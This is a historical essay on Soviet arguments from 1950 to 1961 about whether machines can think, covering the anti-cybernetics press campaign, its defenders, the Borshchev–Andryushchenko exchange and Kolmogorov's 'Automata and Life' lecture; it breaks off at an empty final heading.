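# Slava Gerovitch on Soviet debates over whether machines can think

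## Gerovitch's work and the Soviet attack on "thinking machines", 1950–1954

Slava Gerovitch is a historian of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote the standard English-language history of Soviet cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. Soviet writers argued about it for years, partly over whether a machine can think.

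Gerovitch trained in Moscow, where he wrote a dissertation on artificial intelligence in 1991. In 2001 he published two articles on the early Cold War. *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* describes how military need and ideology together shaped the first Soviet computers, and *Russian Scandals* describes how Soviet critics misread American cybernetics. A 2002 article deals with physiology, where Ivan Pavlov's followers pictured the nervous system as a telephone switchboard and their opponents pictured it as a computer. His book *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), published in Japanese in 2023, covers the whole history and presents Soviet cybernetics as a social movement to reform science and society. A 2011 essay compares American and Soviet artificial intelligence and traces each country's models to its habits of decision-making.

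### The terms of the dispute

Soviet critics judged cybernetics by dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy. It holds that matter comes before mind, and that development produces new qualities that do not reduce to lower ones. On this view, life is more than chemistry, and thought is more than signals in nerves. Critics called a theory idealist if it treated mind or form as independent of matter, and they said this of cybernetics because Wiener described information as something other than matter or energy. They called a theory mechanistic if it explained a higher level wholly by the laws of a lower one, for example by treating the brain's work as merely "mechanical connection and signaling".

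The title of Gerovitch's book refers to two languages, newspeak and cyberspeak. Newspeak, a word he takes from George Orwell's novel *1984*, is his name for the ideological language of late Stalinist science. In one episode he recounts from 1948, Stalin personally edited the biologist Trofim Lysenko's speech against genetics, replacing "bourgeois" as a description of rival theories with "idealistic" or "reactionary". Cyberspeak is Gerovitch's name for the shared vocabulary of information, feedback and control that cyberneticians applied to both people and machines. For example, a person uses cyberspeak when they describe a human brain as having a "channel capacity", an engineer's measure of how much a line can carry.

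### From a magazine cover to a philosophical charge

The Soviet attack began with the cover of Time magazine for 23 January 1950, which showed Harvard's new Mark III computer. The Computer History Museum's record, *Time Magazine cover with Harvard Mark III*, describes the picture as a naval officer with one eye, a cap and two arms, one hand holding paper tape and the other on a teletype key, over the line "Can man build a superman?" The article inside, *The Thinking Machine*, described machines with "superhuman brains" whose designers tried to deny that they were creating intellectual competitors. Harvard had built Mark III for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, and according to Time nearly all existing computers did only military work. Howard Aiken, the head of the Harvard laboratory, also hoped for civilian uses, and told Time that a computer given reports on production, payrolls and bank loans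 should be able to forecast a boom or a depression.

Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, a newspaper for the Soviet intelligentsia, replied on 4 May in "Mark III, a Calculator". *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) quotes his remark that the uniform on the cover showed at once "in whose service" the machine and all American science stood. Gerovitch's Nautilus article, *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), quotes more of the piece. Agapov wrote of the capitalist's "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with obedient robots. He also mocked economic forecasting by computer and said that American businessmen love information as American patients love patented pills. In the passages that Gerovitch and Peters quote, he treats the thinking machine as an American newspaper craze and asks who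 profits from it, but does not argue that a machine cannot think.

Gerovitch infers from the content of Agapov's article that Agapov knew of cybernetics only from that issue of Time, and possibly mostly from its cover. This fits an observation by one of Gerovitch's critics, the Moscow historian of computing Valery Shilov, who notes in the conference proceedings SORUCOM (2014) that the word "cybernetics" does not appear in the article. Agapov attacked a machine, a magazine and Wiener himself, whom he described as old, fleshy and fond of cigars.

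In 1951 the psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky contributed an essay to a volume called *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*. His main target was "semantic idealism", and he treated cybernetics as one variety of it. The volume also listed the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap among the "semantic obscurantists", whose common error, in this account, was to hold that thinking is nothing but operations with signs. If they were right, computers would think, since computers operate with signs. Wiener had warned that the computer revolution was "bound to devalue the human brain", as the industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. Yaroshevsky also wrote that "semanticists-cannibals" concluded from this that a larger part of humanity must be exterminated. Gerovitch points out that Wiener had meant the remark as a criticism of capitalism and wanted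 a society with values other than buying and selling.

On 5 April 1952 Yaroshevsky published an article entirely about cybernetics in the *Literary Gazette*, headlined "Cybernetics – a 'Science' of Obscurantists". Later critics took many of their insults from his two pieces, including "modish pseudo-theory" and "philosophizing ignoramuses". According to Gerovitch in Nautilus, Yaroshevsky had not read anything by Wiener either and based his argument largely on Agapov's.

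Three more attacks appeared by August 1952, in a natural science magazine, a popular technology magazine and a newspaper for medical workers. Critics distorted Wiener's ideas. For example, he had written that "information is information, not matter or energy". Critics turned this into the claim that information had "nothing to do with matter or consciousness", and then concluded that cybernetics was on a "straight road toward open idealism and religion".

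"Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", the most philosophical of the attacks, appeared in 1953 in *Problems of Philosophy*, the leading Soviet philosophy journal, under the pseudonym "Materialist". Shilov identifies "Materialist" as Viktor Kolbanovsky, a philosopher and psychologist who had once directed the Institute of Psychology in Moscow. In Peters's translation, Kolbanovsky complained that cybernetics extended the principles of computing machines to nature and society "without due regard for their qualitative peculiarities", and called this "mechanicism turning into idealism". Gerovitch explains how the critics could accuse cybernetics of both these opposite errors. They considered it mechanistic because it reduced living and social processes to mechanical ones, and idealist because it brought in non-material entities such as information and put mathematical formulae in the place of reality.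 The objection to a thinking machine had changed since Agapov, who had laughed at it as a capitalist's wish. Yaroshevsky had objected to a theory of thought as sign-shuffling, and Kolbanovsky now objected on the general principle that what holds for a calculating machine need not hold for a mind.

The argument that thought has qualities of its own is the best in the series, but it assumes that a machine could never have those qualities, which a cybernetician would dispute. The next year the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* made the verdict official with an entry calling cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". Its anonymous author accused the imperialists of wanting to replace "living, thinking man, fighting for his interests" with a machine in industry and war, which was roughly Agapov's original charge.

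### Repetition or orders?

Gerovitch thinks that Soviet criticism of cybernetics grew in the way a story changes as people retell it, and he calls one part of his book "Serial Reproduction of Criticism". The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied such changes in an experiment that resembled the parlour game "Russian scandal", in which players whisper a story from one to the next and compare the last version with the first. In Bartlett's experiment, one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, a second did the same with the first person's version, and so on. Details that made no sense to the tellers dropped out, and the story drifted towards what they already expected to hear.

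In rough outline, the campaign began when Agapov, a journalist who had to produce anti-American material, used a magazine cover as the basis for an article. The press was frightened, and other writers took his article as a signal from the authorities and joined in. Soviet libraries had withdrawn Wiener's *Cybernetics* from their open shelves after Agapov's attack, so these writers worked from each other's articles and could add accusations that hardly anyone was able to correct.

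Gerovitch draws most of his evidence from the texts themselves. Shilov rejects his conclusion but grants that he has shown convincingly that the critics relied on second-hand sources, with one possible exception, and that none of them engaged with cybernetics on its merits. The phrase "philosophizing ignoramuses" also reappears in an editor's preface to the Russian translation of a paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Peters, who builds on Gerovitch's work, knows of no direct evidence that Stalin took part and finds the campaign "far from masterfully orchestrated". He cites Ilya Novik, a Soviet writer on information theory, who recalled that the philosophers berated cybernetics with a certain indifference and even fatigue.

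Shilov has tried to restore the older view that party and government agencies ran the campaign on purpose. He counts about ten publications, where the American historian Loren Graham had counted three or four, and argues that the small number is weak evidence against a deliberate campaign. Soviet practice was to limit criticism of an alien idea, since too much might make readers curious, and editors and readers took an unqualified article in a central organ as a directive. He also notes that the three attacks of summer 1952 went to press so close together that their authors must have submitted them at nearly the same time, and that two more followed together in 1953.

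Shilov also cites the authors' biographies as evidence. He describes them as tested "fighters on the ideological front", some with ties to the security services and others with something to make up for. Kirill Gladkov, who wrote for the technology magazine, had been an intelligence officer, according to a colleague. The philosopher Bernard Bykhovsky had lost his post after a secret party resolution of 1944. Yaroshevsky was under arrest in 1938 on a charge of plotting to blow up a bridge in Leningrad, and in 1950 he left for Tajikistan because he thought it wiser.

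The dates prove less than Shilov supposes. Three writers who had all read the *Literary Gazette* on 5 April would also have submitted their articles at about the same time, and the earliest of the three issues did not go to press until 25 June, more than eleven weeks later. The biographies show why these men would have either accepted a commission or volunteered. But copying does not rule out an order, because a hack writing to order would copy too. A party instruction that named cybernetics would largely settle the matter, but Shilov does not produce one.

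The instructions that Gerovitch quotes are general. In March 1949 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, required the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* to criticise "modern bourgeois trends in science and technology". In May 1952, a month after Yaroshevsky's newspaper article, the Institute of Philosophy promised to "criticize and destroy" reactionary philosophical trends from abroad. An editor under such pressure could choose to attack cybernetics without a specific order. Yaroshevsky later said that he wrote his 1952 article on his own initiative, but Shilov, citing Gerovitch's book, thinks it much likelier that the newspaper assigned it. In *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR*, Krushanov (2021) argues that nobody could have ordered a national campaign after Stalin's death in March 1953, because the leaders were fighting for power. He concludes that the "Materialist" article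 was probably the idea of the journal's new editor, who wanted to mark his arrival. This is conjecture, and it does not apply to 1952.

On balance, Gerovitch seems right about how the accusations grew. It is less clear who commissioned them, but the evidence fits individual editors working under a general order better than a central plan or pure spontaneity.

### Building computers without calling them brains

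While the Soviet government let its press ridicule thinking machines, it was also paying for computers. In January 1950, the month of the Time cover, it issued a secret decree that set two institutions to work on large high-speed machines, which were needed for calculations for nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defence. Mikhail Lavrentyev, who directed one of the two, told his staff that September that the country was 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and had to catch up within five. In Kiev, a group of 12 designers and 15 technicians under Sergei Lebedev finished the first Soviet stored-program computer, the MESM, in December 1951.

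Gerovitch explains how Soviet computing could continue during the campaign. Soviet scientists faced two conflicting slogans, "overtake and surpass" Western science and "criticize and destroy" it. Computer specialists resolved the conflict by leaving cybernetics to the philosophers and treating computing as purely technical. This was easy because the critics objected to the human–machine analogy, not to calculation. Some of them praised the computer as a real achievement that would free people from "dirty" mental labour.

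A secret 1952 report by Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh is an example of this method. They wrote that the bourgeois press often compared computers with the human brain, and they called such claims "totally absurd". They then argued for funding by pointing out that the Americans had 11 large computers running and 10 more under construction, while the Soviet Union had three under construction. The public would not see the report, so Lebedev and Keldysh may have been protecting themselves before officials, or they may have believed what they wrote.

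The separation extended to individual words. In 1951 a colleague advised Lebedev to avoid the term "logical operations", because logical reasoning belonged to philosophy and the phrase might suggest that machines could think. Engineers wrote "storage" instead of "memory", "data" instead of "information" and "tracking device" instead of "servomechanism". One scientist explained that "storage" or "depot" would not allow Wiener's analogies, yet "these words would still have the same meaning". In 1952 the editor of the Russian translation of an American handbook, *High-Speed Computing Devices*, announced that he had removed its "dubious analogies between people and machines". Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" appeared in Russian as "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission".

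Some engineers joined the philosophers in criticizing cybernetics. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, Ekaterina Shkabara and Lev Dashevsky, who worked on the MESM, were among the scientists who published denunciations of Wiener's cybernetics while praising their own research. Krushanov repeats a rumour from an unnamed source that Shkabara wrote the 1954 dictionary entry. Shilov dismisses the accusation and insists that none of the campaign's authors were engineers or natural scientists. This requires him to discount Gladkov, who signed his article as an engineer and Stalin Prize winner.

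In Gerovitch's judgement, this caution led Soviet specialists to treat the computer as a giant calculator and neglect its uses in biology, economics and sociology, though military secrecy and a shortage of machine time would have held these back anyway. It also kept the people who knew the machines best out of the public argument about what the machines could do. Some of them still read Wiener. A copy of *Cybernetics* circulated in Isaak Bruk's laboratory in Moscow. Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, found another in the secret library of a computer design bureau in 1951 or 1952, and needed a marshal of artillery to vouch for him before he could read it. In 1955 he and two co-authors defended cybernetics in *Problems of Philosophy*, the journal that had printed "Materialist".

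## The philosophers' dispute, 1954–1960: can dialectical materialism allow a thinking machine?

Within months of Stalin's death, Kitov was lecturing on cybernetics at the leading research institutes, which he toured from mid-1953 until 1955 with the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov and other scientists. The lectures were meant to prepare for a public defence of cybernetics. Yury Revich describes them in a short biography of Kitov, which Flores (2022) published in English in *Soviet Cybernetics*, and adds that some members of the party's ideological department supported the lecturers.

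The defence came out in *Problems of Philosophy* in August 1955. According to Revich, Kitov had written it long before, Lyapunov helped him finish it, and they invited Sergei Sobolev, a member of the Academy of Sciences, to sign it too because his name carried authority. All three did military work. *Cybernetics Across Cultures* (Gerovitch, 2024) describes Sobolev as the leading mathematician of the nuclear weapons programme. Lyapunov's institute did calculations for nuclear weapons and rockets, and Kitov's computer centre at the Ministry of Defence double-checked them. Gerovitch points out that such places gave their staff access to recent Western publications and some protection from ideological pressure.

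Dmitry Pospelov, a computer scientist who lived through these events, thinks this protection decided the matter. In his introduction to *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia* (Pospelov and Fet, 1998), he writes that military men, supported by members of the Academy, went on the attack, and that if they hadn't, conservative philosophers would have held the field back for decades, as they had held back genetics. Pospelov was a partisan of cybernetics and disliked what he calls "court philosophy". But he also reports that military men wrote all the first openly published Soviet books on cybernetics, computers and programming, which is a good sign that they could speak more safely than others.

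Philosophers had no such protection. Gerovitch titles one part of his book "Soviet Philosophy Between Scylla and Charybdis", after the two sea monsters of Greek myth that ships had to steer between. Philosophers risked being accused of idealism if they separated thought from the brain, and of mechanism if they explained thought by physics. They also had to guess what the party currently wanted. Gerovitch writes that ideological campaigns changed direction so often that slow thinkers were left with outdated slogans and open to attack. This is roughly what happened to the critics of 1952 and 1953. In the philosophers' own journal, Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov now accused them of a "serious mistake".

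### What the 1955 article allowed a machine to do

Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov compared the computer with the brain part by part. They described a computer as a set of relays, switches that are either on or off, and its work as a long chain of yes-or-no choices in which earlier results limit later ones. In their account, a nerve cell also has two states. It rests until enough of its neighbours fire within a very short time, then it fires too, and for a moment afterwards it cannot fire again. The three men admitted that this picture was very simplified.

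They also compared learning in a computer with the conditioned reflex, the learned response that Pavlov had made famous. A computer keeps its program in the same memory as its numbers, so it can change its own instructions while it works. A programmer can therefore make it respond to a signal more reliably the more often the signal comes, and lose the response if the signal stops.

They were just as definite about the limits of machines. A brain goes on working when some of its cells fail, but one bad contact among hundreds of thousands could stop a machine. The details of the brain's wiring are partly random, while the machines of the day could have no randomness in theirs. The brain also develops itself without end through creative work. Machines, they wrote, "certainly never will replace the human brain", just as an excavator does not replace hands. They even quoted Wiener's remark that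 information is not matter or energy, which the critics had cited as proof of his idealism, and gave it the harmless meaning that any "thinking" a computer does comes from the program a person puts into it.

Unreliable contacts and fixed wiring were facts about the machines of 1955, so they do not justify the word "never." The claim about endless self-development would justify it, but it is asserted without argument.

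Kitov and his co-authors conceded nothing to the ideological charges against cybernetics. They called the modelling of nervous processes "profoundly materialistic", and said that philosophers had condemned cybernetics without studying it because ignorant bourgeois journalists had made a noise about it. They suggested that reactionaries abroad might have spread the idealist reading deliberately to slow Soviet science. They ended by warning against "simplistic, mechanistic interpretations" of the brain. Computer specialists had protected themselves in the early 1950s by avoiding philosophy, but Kitov and his co-authors made philosophical arguments and used the campaigners' own vocabulary against them.

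The Marxist philosopher Ernst Kolman relied on that vocabulary even more heavily in "What Is Cybernetics?", an article in the same issue. According to Wikipedia's *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*, his defence mirrored the Stalinist criticism: he corrected the "deviations" of philosophers who opposed cybernetics and invented Soviet origins for the field. This was probably a good way to make cybernetics politically safe, but it did little to establish what cybernetics was. Kolman's defence also slightly supports Krushanov, who wants to revise the common belief that Soviet philosophers denounced cybernetics.

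Gerovitch writes that the article by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov "effectively legitimized" research in cybernetics. The popular press soon went much further. In 1956 a magazine writer, Petrovskii, wrote that "thinking" machines meant unemployment under capitalism, but under socialism would free people to create, especially to create new "thinking" machines. The leaders of the cybernetics movement disliked such talk. Aksel Berg, the engineer and admiral who chaired the Academy's cybernetics council, declared in 1961 that computers would help man but "will never think". According to Gerovitch, the leaders wanted the public to see the computer as an efficient tool, not an agent. He notes that Soviet writers always put the phrase "thinking machines" in quotation marks. Cybernetics had become respectable partly because its defenders gave up the claim that had caused the most offence.

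### Switchboards and computers

Gerovitch's *Love-Hate for Man-Machine Metaphors in Soviet Physiology* (2002) describes how physiologists had their own debate over machines in the 1950s and 1960s, in which Pavlov's orthodox followers and the "cybernetic physiologists" used competing sets of metaphors. The Pavlovians compared nervous activity to a telephone switchboard. In their theory, the nervous system connects a stimulus to a response much as an operator connects an incoming line to an outgoing one. Their opponents compared the brain to a computer and the body to a servomechanism, a device that measures how far it is from a set position and corrects the error. The disagreement was a real scientific one, because a servomechanism works towards a goal and a switchboard does not.

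Yet each side called the other mechanistic and saw nothing mechanistic in its own comparison. Gerovitch concludes that physiologists and engineers had borrowed analogies from each other so often that the line between the "mechanistic" and the "organic" had blurred. Nikolai Bernstein, a physiologist in the cybernetic camp, had written in 1958 that physiologists often "unwittingly" modelled life on the engineering of their day.

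"Mechanistic" was supposed to mean reducing a higher level to a lower one, but comparing the brain to a switchboard or a computer does not require that reduction. Physiologists seem to have applied the word mainly to machine comparisons other than their own. The charge alone is therefore weak evidence that a theory was reductive, and anyone who brought it against the idea of a thinking machine still had to show where the reduction lay. The two camps were also closer than their insults suggest. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov compared the brain to a computer, but they described learning in terms of conditioned reflexes and presented computer models as a further development of Pavlov's method.

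### Borshchev, Ilyin and Rokhlin: a machine that chooses its goals

In 1959 M. N. Andryushchenko argued in *Filosofskie nauki* (Philosophical Sciences), a journal of Soviet higher education, that a dialectical materialist had to deny that a machine can think. Andryushchenko reasoned that a machine remains part of inorganic nature however complicated it becomes, while concepts are produced by qualitatively different processes. V. B. Borshchev, V. V. Ilyin and F. Z. Rokhlin objected in a letter in the fourth issue of 1960, and the journal printed Andryushchenko's reply directly after it. A U.S. government translation service published the letter and reply in English in spring 1961 as *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (Borshchev, Rokhlin and Ilyin, 1961).

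Everyone in the exchange accepted dialectical materialism, which holds that matter has several "forms of motion" (mechanical, physical, chemical, biological and social), each a level of organisation with its own laws. They disagreed about whether thought could arise in a machine that belongs to the physical level.

Borshchev and his co-authors answered the charge of idealism in a few lines. They argued that a machine is a material object, so saying that it can think does not imply that thought exists outside matter, and they asked, "Where is the idealism here?"

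Borshchev and colleagues spent longer on the charge of mechanism. Their example was Culbertson, who had argued that with enough computer components one could build a robot that behaved exactly like a man, a claim Soviet critics called mechanistic. The group replied that consciousness depends on processes in the brain without reducing to them, just as life depends on physics and chemistry without reducing to those. Life arose when inorganic matter became more complexly organised. They argued that nobody calls a chemist mechanistic for trying to create life in a laboratory, because success would produce a new quality without explaining it away. They asked why the growing complexity of automatic machines could not likewise produce a quality analogous to thinking.

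They relied on the law of the transition from quantity to quality, which Soviet philosophers took from Friedrich Engels. According to this law, gradual changes in amount lead at a certain point to a change in kind, as when steadily heated water turns to steam.

They then raised the objection that their comparison might fail, because life came from lifeless matter but consciousness on Earth came from life. They replied that this treats the only case we know as the only one possible, a "geocentricity" of the kind Engels had mocked. A highly organised system might support consciousness on some other basis, such as a physical one. They added that in a century when people were breaking out into space, we ought to be prepared to meet such a system.

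Andryushchenko had also written that a machine has "no aim, no needs, and no criteria". Borshchev and colleagues agreed that this was true of existing machines, which followed rigid programs, but thought it proved nothing about future ones. To have an aim, on the definition they used, is to picture the result of an action before performing it. They described a machine that would do this:

1. A person writes a general algorithm, which includes some general criteria. One such criterion could be that the machine should preserve its own structure.
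2. The machine takes in information about the world through artificial sense organs. It also holds knowledge that people have collected and written down in a formal language.
3. The general algorithm processes all this and produces several possible command algorithms, each of which is a plan for what the machine should do.
4. The machine compares the plans by the general criteria and selects the best. This selection is the setting of a goal.
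5. The machine carries out the plan it has selected, and so realises the goal.

Andryushchenko had also claimed that people can solve a new problem using knowledge from quite different problems, whereas a machine collects only what is relevant to its current task. They replied that a machine could store such knowledge in its memory and use it later.

An obvious objection to this design is that a person wrote the criteria, so the machine chooses its goals only within limits someone else set. Borshchev and colleagues do not discuss this, but they quote a passage from Lenin that suggests an answer. Lenin held that human aims also arise from the objective world, although people imagine that their aims are independent of it. If Lenin was right, an aim can come from outside and still be one's own. Andryushchenko's reply was mostly about a harder question, whether the machine would care about the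 result at all.

### Andryushchenko: needs, metabolism and society

Andryushchenko began by accusing the critics of vagueness, because they wrote sometimes of a machine that thinks and sometimes of a machine with a quality "analogous" to consciousness. Andryushchenko accepted as "indisputable" that dialectical materialism permits the analogous quality, but rejected the claim that a machine could literally think. Andryushchenko now agreed that this claim was not idealism, but called it a vulgar materialism that reduced thought to physics.

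With these large concessions, Andryushchenko dropped one of the two charges from the campaign of the early 1950s. He also granted that self-organising machines, which contain an element of chance, can find solutions their designers did not foresee. He accepted that a machine like the perceptron, an American device that learned to recognise patterns, resembles a brain more than a digital computer does. Five years earlier, Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov had cited fixed wiring as one difference between machines and brains.

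But a model of a thing is not the thing itself. Engineers can "teach" a toy to go round an obstacle, which looks from the outside like a conditioned reflex. An animal goes round the obstacle because hitting it hurts, but the toy has no such reason, and its designer could just as well have made it hit the obstacle repeatedly. An equally good result also doesn't prove that the same process produced it. Bees build six-sided cells, which give the most room for the least wax. Mathematicians confirmed only in the nineteenth century that this is the best solution, yet nobody concludes that bees think. Andryushchenko quoted Marx's remark that even the worst architect differs from the best bee, because the architect has built the cell in his head before he builds it in wax.

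The passage from Marx supports Andryushchenko less than it seems to, because it refutes only those who infer thought from good results alone. The machine that Borshchev and colleagues described forms several plans and compares them before it acts, which is close to what Marx credits to the architect. Andryushchenko's only answer is that algorithmic information processing occurs everywhere among the higher forms of matter and is no sign of thinking. That may be true of algorithms in general, but it does not address an algorithm that sets up a result in advance.

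The reply's main argument is based on metabolism. A living thing must constantly take in matter, change it chemically and give off what remains. If this exchange stops even briefly, the organism breaks down and cannot recover. This dependence creates needs, which give rise to irritability, sensation and the rest of mental life. Human thought is at a still higher stage because it grew out of life in society and serves society's needs. A machine has no such dependence. A computer standing idle at an exhibition is in no danger, and isolating it from its surroundings is the best way to preserve it.

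Andryushchenko tested this against two popular Soviet books. In *Signal* (1958), the first original Soviet monograph on cybernetics, Igor Poletaev had suggested that a machine that replaced its own worn-out tubes would have a kind of metabolism. Andryushchenko called this frivolous, since a machine with new tubes has not digested anything. Lev Teplov had imagined robot insects that crawl into the sun to charge their batteries and into the shade when the batteries are full. These robots appear to have needs, but one shut away from the light merely stops and starts again when it gets a charge, whereas an animal in that position would die.

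The contrast is a good one because it identifies something the goal-choosing machine lacks. Its makers could tell it to preserve its own structure or tell it not to, and its parts would hold together either way. Still, the contrast is not as clean as Andryushchenko makes it. Tardigrades, animals about a millimetre long or less, can dry out until no metabolism is detectable and revive when they get wet, much like Teplov's insects after a spell in the dark. A more serious weakness is that the argument shows how needs and thought arose on Earth, not that they could arise in no other way. Borshchev and colleagues had already objected to this step. Andryushchenko answered by asking whether it could be chance that all known mental life is organic, and by citing Lenin, who wrote that sensation "in a clearly expressed form" belongs only to the higher forms of matter. But all the known examples come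 from one planet, so they can't establish what is possible elsewhere.

Both sides appealed to the law of quantity and quality, but it gave neither much support. Andryushchenko was right that not every change in quantity produces a new quality, and that the word "complexity" hides a difference between two kinds of change. Adding tubes and circuits can make a device far more intricate and still leave it a physical device, whereas matter reaches a higher form of motion only when a new kind of process takes over and subordinates the older ones. So the law gives no reason to expect that a bigger computer will begin to think, though it allows that one might, which is all Borshchev and colleagues needed.

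The law does not let Andryushchenko rule out a thinking machine either. Every dialectical materialist believed that life had come from lifeless matter, so at least one rearrangement of physical and chemical parts must have led beyond the physical form of motion. The law does not specify which rearrangements can do this, so it cannot show that a rearrangement of electronic parts never could. Andryushchenko proposed metabolism as the deciding factor, so the argument depends entirely on whether thought requires metabolism.

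By the end, the two sides were closer than their language suggests. They agreed that a machine might have something analogous to consciousness, but disagreed about whether anything without a living body could be conscious, a question that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov took up in a lecture the following year. Andryushchenko even expected people to one day build a structure with basic mental functions through organic synthesis and chemistry. The reply closes with only one objection to building one from inorganic material, that contemporary science has no facts in favour of it. This is much weaker than Andryushchenko's original claim that the question was not open to debate.

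## Kolmogorov's case for thinking machines and the replies to it, 1961–1968

Andrei Kolmogorov (1903–1987) was probably the most eminent Soviet scientist to argue publicly that people could build a thinking machine. He gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933. Kinderknecht (Butko) (2020), in *Andrei Nikolaevich Kolmogorov*, quotes the mathematician Vladimir Arnold's remark that only the lives of Kolmogorov, Poincaré, Gauss, Euler and Newton separate us from the origins of mathematics.

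Gerovitch opens his book's chapter on cyberspeak with a part called "Norbert Wiener and Andrei Kolmogorov: Two Mathematicians Tackle Biology". The pairing is fair, since around 1940 the two men independently worked out how to predict a random signal from its past, and in 1940 Kolmogorov also used statistics to defend Mendel's laws of heredity against Lysenko's followers. He was slower to accept cybernetics. The Prague philosopher Ladislav Tondl mentions Kolmogorov's earlier scepticism in a Czech article on the Soviet debate, *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (Tondl, 1963).

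### "Automata and Life"

Kolmogorov gave the lecture "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961, six days before Yuri Gagarin's space flight. He had meant it for the staff and graduate students of his faculty, but it turned into a public event. His colleague N. G. Rychkova wrote a popular account of the lecture for the magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi* (Technology for Youth).

Before the account came out, Aksel Berg of the cybernetics council sent Kolmogorov an inquiry. Kolmogorov replied in the *Letter to A. I. Berg* (1961) that people were uneasy about his theses themselves, not about Rychkova's version, in which he found nothing "criminal". The magazine had agreed to listen to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, if he thought publication inadmissible. Keldysh had dismissed comparisons between computers and brains in 1952, but the account appeared in October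 and November. *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968) reprinted it with a reply by Kolman.

Kolmogorov began with Engels's definition of life as the form of existence of protein bodies. He called it progressive and correct as long as people knew only life on Earth. But space travel, he said, made it possible to meet beings that had the important properties of living and even thinking creatures but were built differently. Borshchev and his co-authors had made much the same point in 1960. Kolmogorov went further and asked why a highly organised being should not take the form of a mould spread over rocks. He dismissed the novelist Ivan Yefremov's idea that all such beings would have two eyes and a nose.

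A wider definition could not depend on what a system is made of, so Kolmogorov proposed a functional one, which defines thinking by what the system does. His example was a material system with which one can intelligently discuss problems of contemporary science or literature. If we agree to call such a system "thinking", he argued, we must admit that people could in principle create one. This argument depends on accepting the definition. His main reason for accepting it was that we know other minds only through behaviour, so someone who denies that science can define thought or will objectively cannot answer a solipsist, who doubts that anyone else has a mind.

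The British mathematician Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether a machine could pass for a human being in conversation. Kolmogorov thought this question was shorter than his own and no worse, but he was less interested in copies of people than in new forms of life that might not resemble us. Tondl objected to Turing's approach because a person may be wrongly convinced that a machine thinks. Kolmogorov's definition is less exposed to this objection because it refers to what the system can do rather than what an observer believes, though somebody still has to judge whether the discussion was intelligent.

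Kolmogorov argued that a machine built from simple switches could do such a thing, because a system of very many elements, each acting purely "arithmetically", can acquire qualitatively new properties. This was the law of quantity and quality again, and by itself it proves no more here than it did in 1960. But Kolmogorov added that nobody imagines a mathematical theorem sits in one nerve cell, and that conscious thought handles surprisingly little information. A slalom skier processes more in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking. A model of conscious thought might therefore need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain. The skier's path is a smooth curve, but Kolmogorov thought the brain most likely produces even this by discrete steps.

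He also used a small calculation to show how large a finite task can be. Suppose that three switches, each with two positions, control a lamp. The switches have 2³ = 8 joint positions. A wiring scheme settles for each of these whether the lamp is on or off, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible schemes, and a patient person could write them all out. With five switches there are 32 positions and 2³², or 4,294,967,296, schemes, which nobody could write out. Kolmogorov sorted numbers accordingly:

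- A number is "low" if one can go through every scheme for that many switches. He put the limit at about 3 for a person and 10 for a machine.
- A number is "medium" if one can go through that many objects one at a time, but not through all the schemes. The limits here are about 1,000 for a person and ten billion for a machine.
- A number is "high" if one cannot go through the objects at all but can still give each of them its own label. For a person this reaches about 1 followed by 100 zeros, and for a machine 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

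Some problems require a search through so many cases that no machine will ever finish it by brute force, even though the number of cases is finite. Kolmogorov concluded that the study of life involves large numbers, not infinity. This matters for his answer to the logicians because he thought that people, too, are systems of finite complexity.

### What he doubted

Kolmogorov was far more critical of the machines of his day. He described to his audience how some of the "composing" machines in the American literature worked. An operator stores about 70 songs or hymns in the memory. The machine takes the first four notes of one, finds every place in the collection where that sequence occurs, picks one at random and copies the note that follows. It then repeats the search with the latest four notes.

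If the machine matches seven notes at a time, it almost never finds a second song that contains them, so it copies the first song to the end. If it matches only two, it has so many possible continuations that the result is a cacophony. Kolmogorov was amused to read solemn claims that raising the number made a machine compose serious classical music and lowering it produced modern jazz. He thought such a machine would imitate only outward features until someone could state objectively how a being that wants music differs from one that does not.

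Kolmogorov also complained that cyberneticians had studied conditioned reflexes, the simplest mental activity, and formal logic, one of the most advanced, but almost nothing in between. He said the mathematical theory of learning covered only very simple schemes, a small part even of what happens in a conditioned reflex. He thought grammatically faultless machine translation was perhaps possible for Latin, but not yet for living languages. He also made fun of a speaker at the Moscow House of Writers who had wanted to hand medicine over to specialists in automatic control. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) quotes him as calling himself "a big sceptic" in practice about whether machines can think.

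Yet he said he was one of the cyberneticians who see no limit in principle to a cybernetic account of life, including human consciousness. The two positions are consistent, but he seems to have worried about how officials would use the sceptical one. When he sent Lyapunov a copy of the letter to Berg, he wondered whether it had been wise to include the point about modest results, which he had written for an internal discussion among cyberneticians.

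A machine that could solve new research problems in physics and point out errors in experts' solutions would come close to what Kolmogorov described, although solving a problem is narrower than discussing it. Anyone who accepts his definition would find it hard to deny that such a machine thinks.

### Two objections he answered in advance

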